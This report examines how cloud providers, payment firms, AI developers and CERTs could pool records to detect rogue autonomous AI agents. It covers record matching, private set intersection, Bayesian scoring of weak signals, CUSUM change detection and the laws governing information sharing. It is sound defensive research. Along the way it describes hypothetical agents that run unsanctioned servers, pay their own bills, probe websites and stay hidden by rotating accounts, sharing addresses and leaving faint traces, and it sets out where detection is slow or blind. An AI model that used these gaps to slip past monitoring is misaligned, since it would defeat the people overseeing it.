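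Frequent changes to identifying details lower m, the probability that a field agrees when two records concern the same agents. If agents used a new email address for every account, m for the email field would be close to zero. A mismatch would then have a weight of almost zero, so it would neither support nor weaken the case for a match. Analysts who kept the old m of 0.3 would wrongly count every mismatch as slight evidence against a match.

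Investigators can often follow agents through a change of accounts, because the old and new accounts tend to overlap somewhere. The same wallet may fund both, or the same server may log in to both on one afternoon. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, noted that a gray-market seller can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so a phone number may turn up at several companies. That number may also link strangers who merely bought from the same seller.

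Companies could use a lasting agent identifier, like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed, to compare their records, but only for agents that carried one.

Comparisons are also less useful if the agents change accounts before the companies compare records. If agents replace their accounts every week and two companies compare lists every month, they may correctly match accounts that are mostly closed already. The companies would learn something about the agents' habits but would have few accounts left to suspend.

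### Many users behind one address

Network addresses appear in more institutions' records than any other detail, but they are less reliable for matching agents across records than they seem. Internet providers ran short of addresses years ago, and many now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* is a study of this practice conducted at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. The practice is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia.

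Website owners already penalize people who share IP addresses. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others. Bots accounted for an average of 7% of requests from the shared addresses, compared with 13.1% from the rest. The owners were probably reacting to the volume of traffic, which is high when a thousand people use one address.

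A hub that used one value of u for all addresses would repeat this mistake. Agreement on an address is strong evidence if the address belongs to one household, but weak evidence if it has a thousand users. The hub would therefore wrongly match customers in Lagos far more often than customers in Toronto. Splink can give less weight to agreement on common values, and Cloudflare has a classifier that distinguished shared addresses from others with 98% accuracy in tests. A hub could avoid much of the error by using both, provided that it had Cloudflare's data or something similar.

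Sharing an address can also hide the size of a population. Forty agents that reach the internet through one address may look like a single busy visitor, and a website operator who blocks the address may believe they have blocked only one visitor.

### False merges

A false merge, which treats two customers as one, can do more harm than an ordinary false alarm because it adds someone else's history to an innocent customer's record. For example, if a startup shares a naming pattern and an address range with rogue agents, its file might include their attacks on a university library.

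Organizations that link records at scale have to decide how probable a match must be before they accept it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the justice system compares prison, probation and court records. If the probability that two records match is above a set threshold, the system treats them as belonging to the same person and assigns that person a new identifier. This is efficient, but anyone who later looks at the combined record may not realize that the match was an estimate.

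Errors can also spread from pair to pair. If account A matches account B, and B matches C, software will normally put all three in one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. If a hub accepts 1,000 links, each with a 99% chance of being right, about ten will be wrong, and any of them could attach an innocent company to a large group of suspicious accounts.

Matching records by hand isn't necessarily more accurate than using software. *Record Linkage*, a set of training slides from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, describes a manual project that needed 3,000 clerks for six months and had a false match rate of 5%. In a later project, in 1990, computers made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks finished in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. Accounts belonging to agents that keep changing their details would probably be harder for both clerks and software to match.

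Fellegi and Sunter allowed for a middle category of possible matches, which a person reviews. This suits a hub, because it can choose its action according to how likely the match is. A 2% chance of a match is a good reason to ask both firms whether the cards also match, but it is far too weak to justify suspending anyone. Even a match that is certain shows only that one customer has two accounts, which can be legitimate, since a marketing agency might have forty.

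### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies are reluctant to hand over customer lists to find out whether they have a few suspects in common. Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries appear on both lists while keeping the other entries secret. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* suggests, among other uses, finding people who claim benefits from two agencies when they are entitled to claim from only one.

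A simpler method, in which the firms hash their card numbers and swap the results, would let either firm look up the other's customers. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters, so a card held by both firms would produce matching strings. But there are few enough possible card numbers that either firm could hash all of them and compare the results with the other's list. *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* (Rosulek and Trieu, 2021) classes this exchange as insecure for that reason.

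The classic solution dates from the 1980s and 1990s and uses the same mathematics as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a common way to set up encrypted connections. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains a version of it. The cloud provider and the AI developer could use it as follows.

1. The firms agree on a very large prime number, p, and a way to turn each card number into a number h. Each firm picks a secret number, a for the cloud provider and b for the developer.
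2. The provider raises each of its h values to the power a, keeps the remainder after dividing by p, and sends the results.
3. The developer raises what it received to the power b and returns the results in the same order. It also sends its own cards, each raised to the power b, in random order.
4. The provider raises the developer's values to the power a.
5. The provider compares the two lists. Every card has now gone through both secret powers, and the order in which that happened doesn't affect the result. A card that both firms hold therefore appears as the same number on both lists.

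As a small example, suppose p is 23, a is 3 and b is 5. The provider turns a card with an h of 4 into 18, and the developer then turns that into 3. The developer turns its own copy of the card into 12, and the provider then turns that into 3 as well. A different card, with an h of 9, ends up as 6. When p is a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the cards from the scrambled values.

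#### What the firms learn

The provider learns which of its cards the developer also holds, and each firm learns roughly how long the other's list is. *Differentially Private Two-Party Set Operations* points out that the matches themselves may be sensitive. If the lists contain only suspicious accounts, a match tells the provider that the developer suspects that customer too. NIST describes a variant that reveals only the number of matches. Two firms could run that first and stop if there were no matches.

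Some versions assume that both sides follow the steps, while others also protect against cheating during the exchange. Neither kind can ensure that the lists are genuine. A firm could add the cards of people it was curious about and see which ones matched. Limiting the length of the lists would reduce this risk. Another of NIST's variants would also reduce it, because a firm commits to its list in advance and can prove that it used the same one with every partner.

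#### What it costs

Comparing the lists takes few computing resources. By Rosulek and Trieu's formula, the classic method would need less than a megabyte of traffic for two lists of 10,000 cards. In *Faster Than Ever*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two lists of about 16.8 million entries each on a laptop. The comparison took 14.4 seconds and 491 megabytes of traffic on a fast local network, and about seven and a half minutes on a slow 10-megabit connection. Protecting against a cheating participant added 0.2 seconds on the fast network.

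The basic method's greater limitation is that it finds only identical entries. It would miss a card number that one firm stores with spaces and the other without, so the firms have to agree on a format first. It also can't detect that two project names follow a similar pattern, and in the worked example a card needed that kind of evidence to be convincing. Researchers are working on ways to match similar entries. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) concerns private matching of values that are close but not identical. *Value-specific Weighting for Record-level Encodings in Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, by Rohde, Franke and colleagues, adapts Fellegi-Sunter weights to encoded records that software can compare for similarity.

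More than two institutions can take part. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) reports tests with up to 15 participants. With about a million entries in each list, the new method needed about a quarter of the traffic of one earlier method. But an ordinary intersection among 15 companies contains only the entries that all 15 hold, and just two of them might know a rogue agent's card. A hub would need a variant, mentioned by NIST, that includes any entry held by at least a minimum number of participants.

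### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested how much institutions gain by analyzing their records together. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses that used 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team planted money-laundering schemes among the payments. Some passed money through many layers of accounts, and others split cash into deposits too small to report. The team measured how many of the launderers different arrangements for analyzing the records would find.

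| What the institutions shared | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, using fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Nothing, using machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Updates to a common model, but no payment records | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |
| Protected records within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| Protected records within each country, and model updates across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
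| Protected records from all six countries | About 75% | 80% |

BIS has summarized this as finding up to three times as much laundering. That figure compares the best shared system with older rules at a single institution, so it reflects better software as well as sharing. A bank could have more than doubled its result by replacing its rules with machine learning, without sharing anything. Sharing still helped considerably, and it was the only way to see the whole of a network that crossed borders. Institutions that shared only model updates found more launderers but tended to miss the connections between them.

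Protecting privacy reduced accuracy somewhat. With unprotected records from all six countries, the best model found about 80% of launderers instead of 75%. The team first tried to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but the encrypted data was too large for machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. They instead encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest. They did not test private set intersection.

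All the data was synthetic. The team modeled the ordinary payments on real ones but based the laundering on techniques investigators already knew. The best models learned from labeled examples of laundering, and a hub looking for rogue agents would have no comparable examples.

A later simulation suggests smaller gains. *Project Hertha*, which BIS ran with the Bank of England, used 1.8 million artificial accounts in one country. On their own, the simulated banks found 44% of the illicit accounts. With leads from an analysis of the whole payment system, they found 12% more, which would bring them to about 49%. The improvement was 26% for laundering patterns the models had not seen before, which is more encouraging for an unfamiliar threat, but models trained without any confirmed past cases did far worse. BIS said in July 2025 that the next phase of Aurora would include real-world trials.

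Neither project had to solve the matching problem that cloud providers, payment firms and AI developers would face. Every payment in Aurora's data listed the sender and the recipient, all 29 institutions used the same format, and no field was blank. No such record links a rented server to the API key that an agent uses on it.

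## Combining weak signals into one estimate

Even if a hub is confident that several records concern the same customer, it still has to judge whether that customer is a rogue agent. Each record may be weak evidence, because ordinary customers leave similar ones. The standard way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule, which also underlies the odds calculation for matching records:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

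The prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence, reflect the base rate. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if rogue agents control the account than if an ordinary customer does. If 60% of rogue accounts and 2% of ordinary ones show a signal, its ratio is 30. When several signals are independent, the hub multiplies their ratios.

### Four signals about one customer

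Suppose the customers whose records reach a hub include one rogue agent for every 10,000 ordinary customers, and four institutions each report something odd about the same customer.

| Institution | Signal | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a rogue agent, from this signal alone | Chance after this signal and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Servers busy day and night | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
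| Payment firm | New wallet that pays only for computing | 10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI developer | Prompts in which an agent plans to pay its own bills | 30 | 0.3% | 38% |
| CERT | Complaint that the customer's server probed a website | 5 | 0.05% | 75% |

The developer's signal is the strongest, but alone it raises the chance of a rogue agent to only 0.3%. All four signals together multiply the odds by 30,000, to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. The CERT's complaint alone would barely raise the chance, but it doubles it when it arrives after the other three.

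The estimate depends as much on the base rate as on the signals. The same signals would give a 23% probability that a customer is a rogue agent if there were one rogue agent per 100,000 ordinary customers, and 97% if there were one per 1,000.

Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection software. Even a test that catches every rogue account has a likelihood ratio of only one divided by its false alarm rate. To reach even odds that a flagged account is rogue from that test alone, the developer would need one that flagged no more than one ordinary account in 10,000.

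A hub also needs to know when an institution looked and found nothing, because alarms alone don't distinguish that from an institution that never looked. If the developer's signal appears in 60% of rogue accounts and 2% of ordinary ones, its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. If the other three signals give a 9% chance that an account is rogue, learning that the developer checked and found nothing lowers it to 4%.

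### When one signal repeats another

As in record matching, overlapping evidence can distort the result. Suppose the payment firm flagged the customer only because the cloud provider had warned it. The payment signal then adds no evidence, and the chance falls from 75% to about 23%. A hub that didn't know about the warning would still estimate 75%.

Signals often overlap partially. For example, a small business that runs software overnight and pays for it automatically from a new wallet would set off both the cloud provider's test and the payment firm's. The hub should therefore estimate how much more common the payment signal is among rogue accounts than among ordinary ones, counting only accounts that already show the cloud signal. If that likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 10, the chance that the account is rogue is 47%.

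Circular reporting occurs when a report returns to its source and looks like independent confirmation. For example, a cloud provider might report an account to a CERT, which circulates a warning. An AI developer reads the warning and puts the account on a watch list, and the cloud provider then hears that the developer is suspicious too. If an analyst counts the original observation three times, its likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). The estimated chance of a rogue agent rises from 0.2%, when the observation is counted once, to 44% without any new evidence.

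According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a US commission mainly blamed American intelligence agencies' misjudgment of Iraq's biological weapons on their heavy reliance on one informant, code-named Curveball, and their failure to scrutinize his claims. Trusting a bad source is a different mistake from counting it twice, but double counting makes it worse, because each repetition of the source's claims looks like another reason to believe them.

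To prevent this, each institution could state what it observed itself, what others told it, and when. The July match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings would have passed this check, since each company found the same server name and storage account in its own investigation. A hub that hides its contributors' names from members would need to keep a private record of where each report began to spot duplicates.

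### Likelihood ratios for an event nobody has confirmed

Likelihood ratios have the same weakness as the m and u values used to match records. The developer can count how many ordinary accounts show a signal, but has to guess the prior odds and the share of rogue accounts that would show it.

Errors in the ratios also multiply. If all four ratios in the example are double their true values, their product is 16 times too high, and the correct chance is 16% instead of 75%. If they are all half their true values, the correct chance is 98%. A hub could reasonably use the 75% estimate to decide which case to examine first, but the estimate would be a poor basis for telling a cloud provider that three in four such customers are rogue agents.

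Simulated incidents could improve the guesses. Public health researchers have used them to prepare for bioterrorism, for which they also have very little real data. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, simulated releases of anthrax spores around Norfolk, Virginia. Their model tracked the spores through the air, then estimated who would fall ill and when those people would see a doctor. It drew uncertain values, such as the incubation period, from plausible ranges. The team added 3,000 simulated outbreaks, one at a time, to real records of clinic visits and measured when an alarm would have sounded.

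A hub would need each simulation to produce several kinds of record at once. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, which covers disease surveillance in England, converts each simulated outbreak into separate streams of data and adds each stream to its normal background. One simulated agent population could similarly produce records of server rentals at a cloud provider, small transfers at a payment firm and scans in a website's logs. Repeating the simulation would show how often each signal appears. It would also show how often signals appear together, which a hub needs to know to correct for double counting.

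Exercises with real agents would be more convincing. A developer could run authorized agents on rented servers, with the participating institutions' agreement, and see which of them noticed. If the developer's signal appeared in 30 of 50 trials, the estimate would be 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 46% to 72%, which is much better than being wrong by a factor of two.

Making the simulated agents realistic is harder. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* bases its simulated outbreaks on a real norovirus outbreak. The logs from Hugging Face and DseWiki could similarly be the basis for simulated network and website records. But the agents in those incidents made no payments, so the simulated payment signals would still depend on assumptions about how a rogue agent spends money.

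### Sending raw evidence or a yes or no

In the example with four signals, each institution tells the hub how strong its evidence is. An institution might prefer to send only a yes or a no, which reveals less about the customer. Engineers call the general problem distributed detection. Much of the research on it follows *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981), which extended the classical theory of detection to several sensors. According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), the early research was aimed at networks of radars. Sending data was expensive, so each radar had to compress its observations before passing them to a central point. A center that receives only summaries generally does worse than one that receives all the observations.

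The hub can lose a lot of information when each institution decides for itself what to report. Suppose each reports a customer only if its own likelihood ratio is at least 100. None of the four signals is that strong, so the hub receives four noes. If 20% of rogue accounts and 0.1% of ordinary ones would reach the threshold, each no has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Four of them lower the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 24,000. The hub would conclude that the customer was less likely than average to be a rogue agent, although the chance given all four signals is 75%.

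An institution has good reasons to set a high threshold when it decides alone whether to suspend a customer, but it should use a much lower one for reports to a hub. Suppose this lower threshold flags 80% of rogue accounts and 5% of ordinary ones. If all four institutions flagged the same customer, there would be an 87% chance that it was a rogue agent. If three flagged it and one did not, the chance would be just 8%. But all four would flag only 41% of rogue agents, and a cloud provider with a million customers would have to report about 50,000 of them.

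Sending a rough grade, such as one of four levels, might be a good compromise. Chamberland and Veeravalli write that in most detection problems, the first few bits of a compressed observation seem to contain most of the useful information. They also found that for some common kinds of signal, many sensors that each send one bit work better than fewer sensors that send more detail. The second result is less helpful to a hub, because it can't add cloud providers and payment firms at will.

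Even choosing the thresholds is difficult. Each institution's best rule is to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold if the observations are independent, but if they aren't, finding the best set of rules quickly becomes too hard to compute. Chamberland and Veeravalli also cite cases in which a few identical sensors do better with different rules, so a hub that gave every member the same reporting threshold could waste evidence.

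### Detecting a change over time

So far, we have applied Bayes' rule to one customer at one moment. A hub could also track totals to detect when they start to rise. For example, a cloud provider might normally flag 100 new accounts an hour as slightly odd, with a standard deviation (typical variation) of 10. If rogue agents began opening two extra accounts an hour, the increase would be too small to notice in any single hour.

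The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test can detect small changes like this because it adds up evidence over time. It comes from industrial quality control and works in three steps.

1. Score each new reading with the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A reading that fits the higher level better gets a positive score, and one that fits the normal level better gets a negative score.
2. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
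3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

If the readings follow a bell curve, the score in this example is 0.2 times the number of standard deviations the reading is above normal, minus 0.02. Five hours of readings might look like this.

| Hour | Accounts flagged | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 93 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 107 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
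| 4 | 112 | +0.22 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 98 | −0.06 | 0.28 |

Before the change, the average score is −0.02, so the total keeps returning to zero, where it is reset. After the change, the average is +0.02, so the total tends to climb. Without the reset, the total would fall far below zero over a quiet year, and the scores after a real change would first have to make up that deficit.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with an even smaller shift, a tenth of a standard deviation, that starts after 500 readings. The shift is invisible on a graph of the data, but with a threshold of 2 the test detected it 60 readings after it began. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

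#### How long detection takes

A simple formula gives the approximate delay when a hub combines several independent streams of data:

detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / (D₁ + D₂ + …)

Gamma (γ) is the mean time between false alarms, and each D is the average information, in nats, that one reading from a stream supplies after the change. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 0.02 nats raise them by about 2%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the output of language models, explains that the detector has to collect ln(γ) nats and receives an average of D nats from each reading. *Distributed Bayesian Quickest Change Detection in Sensor Networks* (2015) shows that the information from separate sensors adds up when a central point has all their data.

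Suppose the data arrive hourly and the hub will tolerate one false alarm a year. A year has 8,760 hours, and the natural logarithm of 8,760 is about 9.1. The cloud provider's stream supplies 0.02 nats an hour, so an alarm would take about 454 hours, or 19 days. Adding three independent streams of the same strength, from a payment firm, an AI developer and a CERT, would raise the total to 0.08 nats an hour and cut the delay to about 113 hours, or just under five days.

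The simple formula somewhat overestimates the delay for such faint changes. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives closer approximations, which put the delay at about nine days for one stream and three days for four pooled streams. These delays are shorter because a lower threshold is enough to keep false alarms down to one a year. Pooling then cuts the delay by about two thirds, rather than the three quarters given by the simple formula.

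Reducing false alarms adds little delay because the formula depends on γ only through its logarithm. Allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year would add about five days to the delay for a single stream and a little over one day for four streams. However, the limit applies to each detector, so a hub running 1,000 detectors for different regions and types of account would get nearly three false alarms a day if each detector averaged one a year.

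With totals, nobody has to match accounts or share customers' names. But the hub learns from an alarm only that something has changed, so the institutions would then have to find the accounts responsible.

#### Yes-or-no messages over time

Local thresholds can also greatly slow a CUSUM test. If each institution reported yes for every hour in which it flagged more than 101 accounts, halfway between the old average and the new one, the messages would keep about 64% of the information in the hourly counts. If it reported yes only above 130, three standard deviations over normal, they would keep about 2%. A team that wants few alarms would naturally choose the second rule, and the hub's detection delay would grow from days to weeks or months.

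Institutions could instead run their own CUSUM tests and report only when these raised an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) compares several ways for a center to combine such alarms. In theory, waiting until every institution's total is above its threshold at the same time detects a change nearly as fast as having all the data, if false alarms are extremely rare. In simulations, this advantage appeared only at unreasonably low false alarm rates. At moderate rates, having each institution send a yes or no about each reading could work better.

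Waiting for every organization's total to rise would also be risky with rogue agents. If a population took over other people's computers and made no payments, the payment firm's total would never rise, and the hub would wait indefinitely.

### What could make the delay longer

The figures of 19 and five days depend on the hub knowing what normal data look like and how they will change. The hub could learn what is normal from experience but would have to guess the change. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that considers a range of possible changes and uses whichever fits the data best. This version usually requires much more computing, because the detector has to go back over past readings instead of just updating a total.

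The formula also treats each hour's reading as independent of the last. But sign-ups rise and fall with the working day, and a busy hour usually follows another busy hour. Buckeridge and colleagues dealt with similar patterns in clinic visits by forecasting each day's total and applying CUSUM to the difference between the forecast and the actual number. This works when the forecast is good, but a holiday or price cut that the forecast doesn't account for could look like the start of an attack.

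#### Streams that move together

The assumption that signals from different institutions are independent may be the least realistic one. If a new consumer agent became popular overnight, sign-ups, payments, model requests and complaints from websites could all increase together. CUSUM would correctly detect a change, but the cause would be harmless.

Counting one stream several times is also damaging. If the four streams were copies of one, pooling them would add no information. A hub that treated them as independent would reach its threshold with a quarter of the evidence it should need. By Ramtin and colleagues' approximation, it would have a false alarm about every two weeks instead of at most once a year.

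The agents might also appear in different records at different times. They may rent servers weeks before anyone complains to a CERT, and until then the CERT's data add only noise. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a remedy in which each sensor sends its running CUSUM total only when it exceeds a set level. This suppresses noise from unaffected sensors and can improve the result. Setting a threshold on the total does less harm than setting a high one on single readings, because the total already includes earlier weak evidence.

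#### Faint traces

Small traces take much longer to detect. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the reason, which is that the delay is inversely proportional to the information in each reading. In the cloud provider's example, halving the number of extra accounts would cut the information to a quarter, so the simple formula would give a delay of 76 days instead of 19. Ramtin and colleagues prove that if a change is faint enough, the delay can become comparable to the time between false alarms, which makes the detector practically useless. Growth speeds up detection, since doubling the number of extra accounts would quadruple the information.

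Traces too faint to detect in any one account may be detectable across many. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) develops a test based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It compares the number of unusual results with the number that chance alone would produce. If a test flags 1% of ordinary accounts, a provider with a million customers should expect about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100. If the provider knew its false alarm rate very precisely, a count of 10,500 would be very strong evidence that something was wrong, even if nobody could tell which 500 accounts were responsible. But if the true rate were 1.05%, ordinary customers would produce the same 10,500 flags.

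#### Statistics against a clear case

A single unmistakable clue could often reveal a rogue population before a hub's statistical alarm does. In Buckeridge and colleagues' simulations, doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case about four days after the release, on average. With one false alarm allowed every ten days, surveillance detected 51% to 59% of outbreaks before doctors did and saved about a day on average. With one allowed every 40 days, it was first in only 19% to 28%, and the average saving fell to about eight hours. A limit of one false alarm a year would be much stricter than either.

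The July link between OpenAI and Hugging Face depended on a clear case of this kind, a set of stolen credentials. A CUSUM test might well have been slower there. It would be more useful against agents that left only weak traces, provided somebody acted on the alarm. Buckeridge and colleagues note that some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could use up all the time surveillance had saved.

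## What the law lets institutions share and requires them to report

An institution's lawyers will usually want to check that it may legally share evidence with a hub before it sends any. In the invented case, the cloud provider, the payment firm, the AI developer and the library each hold a record that would help the others. Under US law, what each may send depends on whether the recipient is another company or the government. European law adds other conditions.

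### From one company to another

The main US law on sharing warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company send a "cyber threat indicator" to any other company for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would normally forbid it.

The act's definition of an indicator covers more than the IP addresses and file fingerprints that security teams usually exchange. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), indicators include information needed to describe or identify malicious probing, a software flaw, the remote control of a hijacked machine or the harm from an incident. They also include any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it.

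The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing if the sender follows the act's rules. The sharing is also exempt from antitrust law, which can otherwise treat exchanges between competitors as collusion.

In return, the sender must check each indicator and remove any personal information that it knows identifies someone and that isn't directly related to the threat. The details that work best for matching records, such as card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers, are often personal. A company may leave them in if they relate directly to the threat, but a cautious lawyer might remove them anyway, leaving the recipient little to match.

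The act does not require anyone to share information or respond to a warning. The cloud provider could ignore an accurate warning about the six servers without breaking this law. The act also leaves contracts between companies in force, so a provider that has promised a business customer confidentiality still has to consider that promise.

The act also doesn't permit companies to exchange customer lists, which affects the list comparisons described earlier. If two firms compare only the accounts they have caught attacking other systems, they can reasonably call the entries indicators, but a list of a million ordinary customers is plainly a customer list. Private set intersection might get around the problem, since neither firm sees the other's full list, but the act doesn't mention the technique and companies could not be sure that a court would accept it.

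### Whether a rogue agent counts as a threat

The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition names no actor, so it doesn't seem to require a human attacker. The act's definition of malicious probing does require the purpose of finding weaknesses, and a lawyer could argue that a program has no purposes. That argument looks weak, because the act is about protecting systems, and the probing endangers them whether a person or a program directs it.

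The act is harder to apply to agents that have not attacked anything. The library's log of odd requests fits the definition, and so does the address of the server that sent them. The other three records show a customer who runs servers all night, a customer who pays $340 and a customer who asks a model about code. These are ordinary business records until somebody connects them to the probing, which makes them attributes of a threat. The companies may have to share the records to discover that connection, but a company that did so could not count on the act's protection.

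The act also excludes any action that only violates a consumer term of service. This might cover an agent that opened an account under a false name, did freelance work and paid its bills. It might also cover the Chinese companies that used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, because they broke Anthropic's rules without necessarily harming the security of any system.

Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add terms for new threats such as distillation attacks, which Anthropic has suffered (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company's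 lawyers might also decide that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but they could take a while to reach that conclusion.

### Customers' messages and bank secrecy

Another US law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. Exceptions apply, for example, when the customer consents or the company needs to protect its own rights or property. These companies may share customer records such as names, login times and network addresses with other companies, but they generally can't volunteer them to a government body without a reason the law recognizes, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

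The cloud provider could therefore tell the AI developer which customer was using a server more easily than it could tell the police. The AI developer's prompts and replies are harder to classify because Congress wrote the law with email and rented data processing in mind. Lawyers can argue about whether a conversation with a model is a protected communication.

The 2015 Act overrides these limits for most kinds of indicator, but indicators in its catch-all category remain subject to other laws. A prompt in which an agent plans an attack might fit one of the specific categories. A prompt in which an agent plans to pay its own bills, the strongest of the four signals in the earlier example, would probably fall under the catch-all. If the 1986 law protects that prompt, the developer could share it only under one of that law's exceptions.

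Payment firms face a stricter rule. A firm that has filed a suspicious activity report may not tell a cloud provider anything that would reveal the report exists. This secrecy keeps suspects from learning of the report and protects innocent customers' reputations. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the firm may still be able to disclose the wallet address and the $340 payment, subject to other privacy rules. But an employee would find it awkward to explain an interest in the customer without hinting at a report. Section 314(b), which gives banks legal protection when they compare suspicions, doesn't cover exchanges with cloud providers or AI developers.

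### Between companies and the government

Companies also worry that a government agency could publish what they share or use it against them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that under the 2015 Act nobody can obtain the shared information through a freedom of information request, and regulators can't use it in proceedings against the company. Protection from lawsuits is strongest for information sent through designated Department of Homeland Security channels, so an engineer who phones a contact at another agency may have less protection.

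An AI developer that reported its own agents could rely less on the rule about regulators, because the rule covers only a company's lawful activities. Agents that break into other people's systems may have involved their developer in unlawful ones.

Federal agencies, unlike companies, are required to share indicators with the private sector. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this sharing must be timely and must include classified indicators for people with the right clearance. The main automated route is Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that sends indicators directly between computers. Companies can contribute, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most of the indicators come from government agencies. A cloud provider that joined would therefore learn far more about what the government had seen than about what payment firms had.

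The government can't make up for this by demanding records under the act, which forbids agencies to require information from companies or to withhold indicators from those that send none. The law firm WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) concluded that broad government collection of traffic on private networks was also unlikely to meet the act's requirements. Daniel told Roll Call that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service, had sent fewer alerts over the past year, and he blamed reduced staffing and funding.

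The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council held meetings between federal officials and companies from sectors such as energy, banking and communications. The Department of Homeland Security had exempted it from the federal law that makes advisory committees meet in public and open their records, so companies could describe weaknesses without their competitors or the press listening. The department ended the council in March 2025, and ANCHOR-CI is its successor. The department can give a new council the same exemption, and without it few companies would discuss an unconfirmed suspicion about their own customers or agents. The exemption makes meetings private, but it doesn't give companies general permission to hand over customers' records.

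### Across borders

The 2015 Act's permission to share extends to companies abroad but not to foreign governments. An American cloud provider could send an indicator to a German company under the act's protection, but it would have to rely on other law to send the same indicator to Germany's national CERT. Sending it to the CERT wouldn't be illegal for that reason, but the provider would lose the act's protection from lawsuits on the route that a national CERT would most want companies to use.

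A European company that shares warning signs has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, which often includes an IP address. Its preamble lists network security, including the work of CERTs, as a legitimate reason to process personal data. The company still has to show that it needs to share the data, that it shares no more than necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. To send the data outside the EU, it also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as contract terms that the European Commission has approved.

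The GDPR protects people, not AI agents, but it can still apply to data about an agent's account, because a provider can seldom be sure that no person is behind the account, and a stolen card or email address belongs to someone. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and the American liability shield would not protect a company from a European regulator. A company with customers on both continents may follow the stricter rules everywhere.

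### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress passed the 2015 Act for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. The act lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In September, a temporary funding bill extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), and Bureaucracy Times still gave that expiry date on November 23.

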